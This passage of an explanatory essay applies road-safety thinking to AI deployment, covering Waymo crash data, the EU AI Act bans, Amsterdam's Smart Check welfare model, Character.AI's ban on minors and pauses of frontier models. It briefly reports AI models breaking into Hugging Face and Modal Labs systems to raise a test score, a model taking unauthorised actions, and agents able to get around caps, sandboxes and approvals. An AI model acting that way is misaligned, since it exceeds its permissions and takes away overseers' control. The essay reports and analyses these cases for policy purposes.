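The benefit of a safety device depends on how many cars have it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automatic braking prevents 40% of a certain type of crash in cars that have it, but only 10% of a town's cars do. It then prevents 4% of those crashes across the town. If traffic calming throughout the town prevents 15% of them, it does more good, although its effect on any one equipped car is smaller. If a law raised the share of cars with automatic braking to 90%, the device would prevent 36%.

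The same calculation can count against street design. A roundabout protects people at one junction, while a braking system works on every road the car uses, including rural roads that no agency will rebuild for decades. The ranking therefore seems right for an optional device and a well-used city street, but doubtful for a device that the law requires in every car. Ederer and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that regulation could turn a measure that depends on drivers' effort into one that works by itself, for example by requiring steering wheels that detect alcohol. They also put vehicle safety features for commercial fleets at the base of the pyramid, next to housing and zoning.

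American vehicle safety programmes mainly benefited people inside motor vehicles, and pedestrian deaths have risen sharply in recent years. An airbag, for example, does not protect a pedestrian hit by the car. McLeod and Curtis had earlier applied the workplace hierarchy to roads. Ederer and colleagues object that this hierarchy puts road engineering and vehicle engineering in one category, although the two differ in how many people they reach and how much effort they require.

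A speed limiter is a vehicle device that acts on the hazard itself, because it limits the car's energy before any crash begins. *The Ultimate Safe System* (2022) notes that manufacturers sell cars capable of well over twice the country's highest speed limit, and that governments allow this even though the technology to prevent it exists. Researchers have predicted that systems that adapt a car's speed to the local limit could reduce urban crashes by up to a third. Most of the benefit of lower speeds could therefore come from the car, before any street is rebuilt. The obstacle is largely political, since many drivers object to a device that restricts how fast they can drive.

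### The case for less driving

Litman (2025) argues in *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm* that conventional safety policy treats driving as basically safe and looks for special dangers, such as drunk, distracted or very young drivers. In Litman's view, all driving is dangerous to some degree, so the total amount of driving is a risk factor. Governments can reduce driving with better public transport, charges for roads and parking, insurance priced by distance, and homes closer to shops and jobs.

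The choice of statistic can hide this risk. Suppose each person in a country drives 10,000 km a year, and 8 people die for every billion kilometres driven. That is 80 deaths a year per million residents. Over the next decade cars and roads improve, and deaths per kilometre fall by 20%. If people also drive 25% more, there are still 80 deaths a year per million residents. A transport ministry that measures only deaths per kilometre would report a success. Litman wants agencies to report both rates and to include the danger that drivers create for other people.

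American road deaths peaked in 1973, fell until 2011 and then rose. Between 2014 and 2024, deaths per resident rose by 13% in the United States and fell by 19% in Europe, leaving the American rate 2.6 times as high. Litman attributes the European decline to stronger safety programmes and stricter vehicle standards as well as more ways to travel without a car, so Litman's inference that better roads, better cars and safety campaigns have reached their practical limits goes too far. Compact neighbourhoods with good alternatives to driving have about a fifth of the death rate of sprawling ones, but their traffic is often slower too, so the difference can't be attributed to less driving alone.

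Congestion charges come closer to a test, since they change the amount of traffic but leave the streets much the same. After London and Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the centre, traffic and injury crashes both fell, according to the World Resources Institute's *Saving Lives with Sustainable Transport*. It also reports safer streets along new rapid bus lines in Bogotá, Guadalajara and Ahmedabad. However, the institute warns that reducing traffic doesn't fix a badly designed road. The remaining drivers may go faster with fewer cars in front of them.

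Vision Zero programmes paid little attention to the amount of traffic, perhaps partly because of their goal. In a finished Safe System no foreseeable crash kills anyone, so the amount people drive would not affect the number of deaths. But no country has finished building one, and doing so takes decades. Until then, every extra kilometre driven on an unimproved road adds risk. The focus on the final state seems to have led planners to undervalue reducing traffic, which mainly helps while the system is being built.

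The criticism still applies to some current plans. The climate charity Possible praises much of London's Vision Zero plan, including its public health approach, but says the plan doesn't make clear how the city will cut traffic as far and as fast as needed.

Walking and cycling are among the more dangerous ways to travel in developed countries, so a person who gives up the car may become less safe while other people become safer. A systematic review of 30 analyses found that the health benefits of the extra exercise far outweighed the added danger. That supports the switch overall, but cyclists on roads with fast lorries are still at risk, which gives governments a reason to build separate cycle paths while encouraging the switch.

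### What the Stockholm expert group recommended

In February 2020 ministers from more than 80 countries met in Stockholm to discuss road safety. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Global Ministerial Conferences on Road Safety* describes how the agency convened an international group of academics beforehand to advise the ministers. The group made nine recommendations for halving deaths and serious injuries by 2030.

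The group recommended both technology and structural change. For technology, it wanted every new vehicle worldwide to meet minimum safety standards. Forty countries had adopted at least seven of the eight standards that the World Health Organization considers most important, while 124 had adopted one or none. The group also wanted governments and companies to use their own vehicle purchases to create demand for safer cars.

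On the structural side, it recommended a limit of 30 km/h in urban areas unless there is strong evidence that a higher speed is safe, and funding to rebuild existing roads on Safe System principles. It also recommended shifting travel from private cars to walking, cycling and public transport, citing evidence from four European cities that restrictions on cars work best alongside better alternatives. By 2020, leading advocates of the Safe System had accepted the case for less driving, at least in their written recommendations.

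The group didn't rank the nine recommendations, so a minister who could afford a bus network or a programme of median barriers, but not both, would have had to look elsewhere for guidance on which to choose.

It was cautious about driverless cars. It said automation would almost certainly save lives over the following decades, but noted wide disagreement about how many, how soon, and how many people imperfect systems would kill in the meantime. It added that simpler automation, such as stability control and automatic braking, was already saving lives. In *Experts call for halving fatal road accidents by year 2030* (2020), Magnus Granström also named over-reliance on automated vehicles as an obstacle to the target. A city that expects driverless cars to solve its road safety problem within ten years can use that as an excuse not to build barriers now.

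### Objections to aiming for zero

The most serious objection to Vision Zero is to its refusal to trade lives for other benefits. Elvik, who later studied Norway's results, argued in 1999 that giving road safety absolute priority would divert money from preventing other deaths, so more people might die overall. Suppose €100 million spent on barriers along quiet rural roads would save five lives, while the same sum spent on treating heart disease would save twenty. If a government builds the barriers because it considers no road death acceptable, fifteen more people die than if it had funded the treatment.

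Defenders of Vision Zero reply that the policy doesn't give safety priority over everything else. If it did, governments would have to stop all traffic immediately. They accept compromises, but consider each one unsatisfactory and expect to replace it when a better arrangement becomes possible. They compare this with policing, where no government calculates the ideal number of killings, yet no police force has an unlimited budget. Airlines and railways already work to a similar standard, and few people complain that they are too safe.

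This reply answers the charge of fanaticism but doesn't solve the budget problem. A government still has to decide how to spend this year's €100 million, and calling the compromise temporary doesn't help it choose. Tingvall's own formulation helps a little, because it allows a planner to pass over a life-saving measure if a more cost-effective one would give the same safety benefit. That permits comparisons between road measures but not between roads and hospitals. The objection has had limited practical force so far because many Safe System measures, including the Dutch programme, have been good value. It will become stronger as countries finish the cheap measures and each further life costs more to save.

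Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, objects that people accept deaths in skiing and swimming because participants choose the risk, and that driving is a similar private activity. But most people who die on the roads did not want to take a risk. They needed to get somewhere, and pedestrians have no say in how fast cars go. Elvebakk also objects that interlocks and similar devices are paternalistic. An interlock physically prevents drunk driving, whereas a ban leaves the driver able to break the law. Drivers do lose some freedom, but this is not paternalism, because drunk drivers endanger others. About a quarter of American traffic deaths among children under 15 involved alcohol.

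Other critics say that an unreachable goal will demoralise the people responsible for it, or that concentrating on deaths and serious injuries neglects the suffering and cost of minor ones. Interim targets partly address the worry about morale. The objection about minor injuries is fair, but few people would give up a reduction in deaths to prevent them.

*The Ultimate Safe System* makes the opposite criticism of current practice, that it is not strict enough. Under most national strategies, road users share responsibility for safety and must obey the rules, so road agencies can blame them after almost any crash. The paper describes operators of mountain roads who declined to install barriers above a cliff because, they said, the road was safe for anyone who drove carefully. It proposes defining a road system as safe only if nobody can die or be seriously injured in it, whatever they or other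 people do.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a hard case for applying the hierarchy of controls to AI. If a city keeps AI out of its taxis, people drive them instead, and because people get tired, drunk and distracted, they may well be a worse hazard than the AI.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or 3 instead of about 58. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at junctions and 48% for those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

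Waymo made this comparison itself. It took its own crash figures from the reports that federal rules require of driverless car operators, and the human figures from police records in the same cities. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. It also weighted the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%, so the main result doesn't depend on it. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and the police records likewise leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo car braked oddly and two other cars collided as they avoided it, that crash would not count against Waymo.

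Researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kind that people normally report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the data comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The study is not completely independent, because some of the mileage data came from Waymo.

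The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. IIHS, which counted all reportable crashes, found only 35% fewer there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Waymo, which counted only crashes with injuries, found a 90% reduction in San Francisco, the largest of any city. Police in different cities may also record crashes differently. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the measure, but both analyses show a benefit in every city for which they give results.

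The evidence is thinner for deaths, which matter most under Vision Zero. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring three or four deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. That distance is also less than 0.01 per cent of a year's driving in the United States. By the test Ederer and colleagues apply to automatic braking, driverless taxis have so far protected very few people.

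Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% doesn't show how its cars compare with people there. The company had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The company's corrections had failed to stop such incursions before. On Highway 280, a Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

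Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. This was its second freeway pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the ban as temporary.

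A freeway is normally a reasonable place for fast cars because barriers separate opposing traffic and nobody is on foot. During a construction closure, though, workers may be standing on the road behind a row of cones. A car at 100 km/h has about eleven times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, the proposed maximum where cars can hit people, so the department had good reason to act before anyone was hurt. The incident with three cars also illustrates a risk that is smaller with human drivers. All the cars run the same company's software, so when one misreads a situation, others are likely to misread it too.

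In the terms of the hierarchy, California eliminated one use of the system and kept the rest. Waymo's cars could still drive on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is strong, but lost access to freeways, where they had a recurring fault and no published comparison with human drivers. This is more sensible than a complete ban or waiting for more crashes. The drawback is that some passengers will make the same freeway trips in cars with human drivers. The head of an association of state highway safety officials complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Whether the ban makes freeways safer depends on how the two kinds of driver compare there, which neither side has shown.

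A driverless taxi also leaves some of the structural problem in place. It weighs as much as an ordinary car, and its safety depends on software that detects and responds correctly every time. If it is cheap and convenient, people may take more trips by car. Roundabouts and 30 km/h streets reduce the harm from a mistake, whether by a human driver or by software, so a city that welcomes driverless cars still has reason to build both.

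### What carries over to AI

Road engineers made progress when they recognized that energy causes the harm in a crash and set out to control it directly. A lower speed helps in nearly every kind of collision, including ones nobody predicted. In an AI system, the closest counterpart to energy is what the system can do without human approval, including how much money it can move, which records it can delete and whom it can contact. The invoice assistant's payment limit likewise caps the loss whether the assistant makes a mistake or a criminal tricks it.

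The argument about coverage also applies to AI, where it can favour either kind of measure. A company's careful instructions to its own assistant do nothing about the other programs that can pay from the same account, whereas a limit at the bank covers all of them. But when the developer of a widely used model improves its safeguards, the change can reach every business that uses the model, while a business that declines to deploy it protects only itself and the people it deals with. Elimination by a single organisation can therefore do less good in total than a weaker measure that reaches everyone. Someone comparing the two should ask what share of the relevant decisions each would affect, just as a road agency should ask how many cars have automatic braking.

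Interim measures should make the lasting measure easier to add, as the painted median leaves room for a cable barrier. A company might, for example, have a clerk approve each of the assistant's payments while it builds a web form that would make the assistant unnecessary. If the approvals go smoothly for a few months, the company may cancel the form. To prevent this, it can set a date for the replacement when it introduces the approvals, and keep other systems from coming to depend on the assistant in the meantime. *The Ultimate Safe System* describes a similar problem with mountain road operators. A company that tells its staff they are responsible for checking the assistant's work can blame the clerk for every error and never fix the cause.

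### Where the comparison fails

AI has no measured equivalent of kinetic energy. Estimates of the chance of surviving an impact at a given speed vary, but they are good enough to set a speed limit. Nobody can calculate a level of autonomy or capability below which an AI system is safe for people. In narrow cases, something else can be measured instead, such as the amount of money an assistant can pay out in a day. But money is a poor measure of the harm from a leaked medical record or bad advice about a drug, and these harms have no common unit that would allow them to be added together.

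Human tolerance of impact is also fairly stable. The people in De Haven's study of falls had bodies much like ours, so a barrier that could save a driver thirty years ago can still do so. An AI developer, however, may replace its model several times a year. Each version may fail in different ways, so test results for one are weak evidence about the next.

Road safety research deals mainly with mistakes. *The Ultimate Safe System* suggests that deliberate circumvention, such as tampering with a speed limiter, may fall outside what a safe road system has to prevent, at least for now. That is reasonable for roads, because few people try to defeat a roundabout. But an AI assistant that reads email from strangers faces people who look for ways to defeat its safeguards, so a safeguard's measured failure rate can become out of date as soon as someone finds a new weakness. Since an attacker cannot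 misuse a function that isn't there, this is a reason to rely more on elimination for AI than road agencies do for roads.

Road agencies also have to start with what previous generations built. *The unsafe system* (2025), from the British transport research company TRL, says that existing designs and ways of working are often directly opposed to Safe System principles, so professionals have to overcome them before they can make roads safe. A city cannot remove its road network and start again, and its residents still have to get to work. Many organisations considering an AI system have a much easier choice, because they already have a way of doing the task and can keep it by not buying the system. They lose this option once staff have forgotten the old procedure, and some organisations never have it because the AI arrives in an update to software they already use.

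## Not deploying an AI system, or withdrawing it

There are five main ways to keep an AI system out of use. A legislature can ban a practice, a developer can withhold a model, and a buyer can decline one. An organisation can also withdraw a system it already uses, and a provider can close a system to one group of users. All five are forms of elimination, but they differ in who decides, why, and who or what does the task afterwards.

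| Form | Who decides | Usual trigger | What replaces the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal prohibition | A legislature | A use that lawmakers consider unacceptable even with safeguards | Any lawful method, or nothing |
| Withholding a model | The developer | Worrying test results, a security incident or weak safeguards | An older model, or access for selected customers only |
| Declining to buy | The organisation that would use it | A poor pilot, high cost or difficult installation | The existing procedure |
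| Withdrawal after use | The operator, often under pressure from courts, journalists or voters | Evidence of harm or failure in real use | The old procedure, if staff can still carry it out |
| Closing to one group | The provider | Signs that the group is especially vulnerable, or lawsuits | A restricted version for that group |

### Bans

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The original list has eight entries:

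- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- building face databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or school
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live facial recognition by police in public places

Some of these have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person, for example.

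The Act bans these uses but leaves the underlying models on sale. An employer may use a model to summarise staff meetings, but not to judge from webcam footage whether staff are bored. The bans apply to every provider serving the EU, so a customer cannot lawfully get the banned service from a less careful competitor.

Amnesty International considers AI risk profiling discriminatory and wants lawmakers to ban it, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). A ban would go further than the AI Act, which classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk but allows authorities to use them, subject to requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

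### Buyers who decline

Buyers usually reject AI systems for more ordinary reasons. FMOL Health, a hospital group in Louisiana, cancelled a contract for a billing tool before it went live because installing it was far more complicated than the group had expected. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator that directed patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month were using it. Both cases appear in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

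*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended its pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' tumours and treatment, when accuracy levelled off near 80%. Whether 80% is good enough depends partly on how long the errors take to find. Suppose one record in five is wrong and nobody knows which. A registrar then has to check every record and redo a fifth of them, and any errors the registrar misses stay in the registry. The tool saves time only if checking a record takes less than 80% as long as writing it from scratch.

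An imperfect tool can still be worth having if the current method is also imperfect. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws lessons from the cancer registry in British Columbia, recommends considering the time a tool saves even when people have to correct its output. In its example, the existing system sends staff 400 irrelevant pathology reports along with every 1,000 relevant ones. A tool that removed half of the irrelevant reports would save work, provided it didn't also discard relevant ones.

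None of these buyers had to show that a tool was dangerous, because even a small risk is a reason to leave out a tool that does little good.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

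The designers followed most of the available advice. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer checked whether each one deserved an investigation, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

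The training data was a weak point. The city used the results of about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice that had influenced them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. City staff also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

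The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model flagged about 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, roughly 18 of them wrongly, and about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, roughly 14 of them wrongly. By this measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to be flagged for a needless investigation. Among the people it flagged, however, the error rate was higher for Dutch applicants (40%) than for others (33%), which is a bias against Dutch applicants.

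Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, the team did the reverse. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

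The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and remove age. But in March 2022, before the first bias results, it asked the city to stop the experiment altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead.

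The live pilot ran in 2023 (April to July according to the city, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports), and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

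Some staff wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Stopping was reasonable, though the evidence against the model has limits. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which it could easily have fixed. With only 1,600 applications divided among several groups, chance may explain some of the reversal in bias. But the bias correction had worked in tests and then failed on real applicants, and nobody could explain why. If the city had continued, it would have been testing the model on people who depended on the money, without knowing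 which group the next version would treat unfairly.

The procedure that replaced Smart Check has a similar fault. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Withdrawing the model ended the extra investigations but left that bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the outcome was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. A member of the Participation Council said the group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. For an applicant, the hazard is a needless investigation, and a city that wants to remove it has to investigate fewer people, whether caseworkers or a model do the screening.

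### Withdrawal after harm

Other authorities stopped much later than Amsterdam. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles in its childcare benefits system, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal put families into debt and brought down the government in 2021. Switching off such a system protects future applicants but doesn't repay anyone's debt, so a late withdrawal also requires a review of past decisions.

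*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled. The systems were used in areas such as fraud detection, child welfare and policing, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The reasons for cancelling them included doubts about whether they worked, court cases and public opposition. The study predates the spread of chatbots in government offices. It covers only cancelled systems, so it cannot show how many harmful ones stayed in use or whether the public was better off after a cancellation.

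Carnegie UK (2022), which published the study with Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, urged policymakers to introduce more safeguards. The cases give equally good reason to ask first whether an agency needs a predictive system at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised that question more than a year before the pilot, when deciding against the system would have saved much of the money.

### Closing a chatbot to children

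Character.AI lets people chat with millions of user-created characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself, and that regulators were asking questions. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company's head told the BBC, in *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, that it would develop role-play and games for them, which would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot.

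The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A filter can block a sexual or violent message, but it does little when the hazard is the conversation itself, such as when a child becomes attached to a character and stops seeing friends. Companion apps can also encourage attachment by design. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps, including Character.AI, and found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving.

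Closing a system to one group depends on recognising who belongs to that group. Before the ban, Character.AI users typed in their own date of birth and could easily give a false one, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Character.AI introduced a new age-assurance system with the ban, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. A teenager who passes as an adult can use the system as before, so this form of elimination relies on an active safeguard, the age check.

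Sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases in which a company removed, restricted or changed an AI companion, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language, and forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no help with the transition.

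The study measures what people wrote on forums, where the most upset users may post most. It also doesn't measure any harm the restrictions prevented. It gives little reason to leave children in open-ended chats, but good reason to withdraw companions more carefully. In 20 of the 30 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or find mental health support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes some users who favoured stronger protection for minors but thought that abruptly removing all access took away something that helped them cope.

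### Withholding and pausing frontier models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, then larger ones. About six months after the announcement, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which OpenAI itself did not release until November. The delay gave OpenAI some time to study misuse, but OpenAI could not by itself stop others from releasing a similar model.

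Developers now decide whether to deploy or withdraw AI systems under written policies. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must assess a model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks and assess them again, which can mean restricting, withholding or recalling the model. This makes elimination a possible outcome, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the requirement.

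OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It also allows OpenAI, under certain conditions, to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This exception reflects the argument that holding back is pointless if another company goes ahead.

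Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In June it argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, as Quartz (2026) reports. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

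Both companies nevertheless paused some training that summer, each on its own. OpenAI stopped after its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and at Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The criteria gave the pause a definite purpose and made it harder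 to end early. But the pause was voluntary, so outsiders cannot count on Anthropic doing the same next time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

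The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible when other companies carry on and Anthropic's research continues. But the estimate comes from a model and covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that could have let thieves steal the next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

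### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) propose a permanent limit on AI autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. At the bottom of their scale of autonomy, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and how many steps to take. At the top, it can write and run new code without limits set by its developers. They argue that risks to people increase as people give up control, and they find no clear benefit that requires giving up all of it.

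The case against fully autonomous agents is strongest when applied to safeguards. Spending caps, restricted test environments and requests for human approval are all limits set in advance, and an agent that can write and run any code may be able to get around any of them. This final increase in autonomy therefore weakens every safeguard at once. An agent with slightly less freedom can do most of the same work while a person approves irreversible steps. A developer who removes the last limits gains a little convenience but loses the means of correcting mistakes.

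This argument applies even if the agent isn't malicious. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing an ordinary goal, a better test score.

The proposal may understate the gain from full autonomy. A business may want an agent because nobody has to approve its actions, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day will soon stop reading them. But if people cannot supervise an agent properly, that is also a reason to give it fewer powers. Deciding which powers to remove is harder, because coding agents already write and run their own programs, usually inside a restricted environment. A workable version of the proposal would forbid developers to remove that restriction, which would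 eliminate one dangerous function and keep the rest of the agent.

### When refusal removes harm and when it moves it

The main objection to not deploying an AI system is displacement, meaning that the harm moves to another system, provider or procedure. A teenager who loses an AI companion may well look for another one, whereas factory workers don't look for the solvent TCE elsewhere when their factory stops using it.

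After Character.AI's ban, teenagers on Reddit asked for alternatives and small developers advertised to them, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who runs the platform HereHaven, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Many of these services check age with only a tick box. The developer of Seewa AI could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. Another platform, OpenCharacter, let users connect models with their safety training removed.

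A teenager who moves to one of these sites is probably worse off, but the evidence doesn't show that most teenagers moved. SiliconANGLE estimated that the ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or two million people. OpenCharacter reports 100,000 users and Seewa AI had nearly 400. Even if every OpenCharacter user were a teenager whom Character.AI had turned away, they would make up 5% of the two million. Others may have gone to larger uncensored services or lied about their age, and nobody has published a count. The ban may have reduced total harm while increasing it for a minority, perhaps the most attached users, who have the most to lose.

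A law that covers every provider makes it harder for users to switch to another one, provided that regulators can enforce it against small providers. British campaigners complain that small but risky platforms escape the Online Safety Act. Cristina López G, who has studied harmful chatbots, warns that closing sites one by one doesn't remove the demand, and that some users teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards.

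The objection is much weaker when one organisation controls access. No rival could have scored Amsterdam's welfare applicants after the city stopped, because only the city can send its investigators to their homes. If a company refuses to give an email assistant access to its bank account, no competing assistant gets that access instead. Refusal then removes the system's own harm and leaves the harm done by the people who take over the task. That harm can be small, as with an experienced clerk paying invoices, or large, as with a tired driver replacing a driverless taxi that crashes less often. An organisation needs to measure its existing procedure to tell which applies. Amsterdam did this for its caseworkers and found that they were biased too.

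Withholding a model prevents harm only for as long as others lack the same capability. If people can already download an equally capable open-weight model, refusing to release another one protects few people from misuse. If rivals are months behind, the delay gives defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find. Withholding a model is also reversible, since the developer can release it later, whereas it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

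Displacement, the claim that a rival would take a company's place if it stopped, is a convenient argument for companies that want to continue. If every company expects the others to carry on, each has a reason not to stop, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace, and each decision to continue confirms what the others expected. To show that displacement is more than a possibility, a company that relies on this argument should at least be able to name the rival, say how soon it would step in, and explain why the rival's system would be no safer.

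## Using a simpler or non-AI alternative

An organisation that turns down a capable AI system usually still has a job to do, such as paying invoices or choosing which pupils get a tutor. The next option in the hierarchy is substitution, and the substitute can be anything from a paper checklist to a narrower AI system. It may do the job worse, but for predictions from a table of facts about people, researchers have found that the difference is often very small.

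### From a checklist to an agent

A company could handle its suppliers' invoices at five levels of capability.

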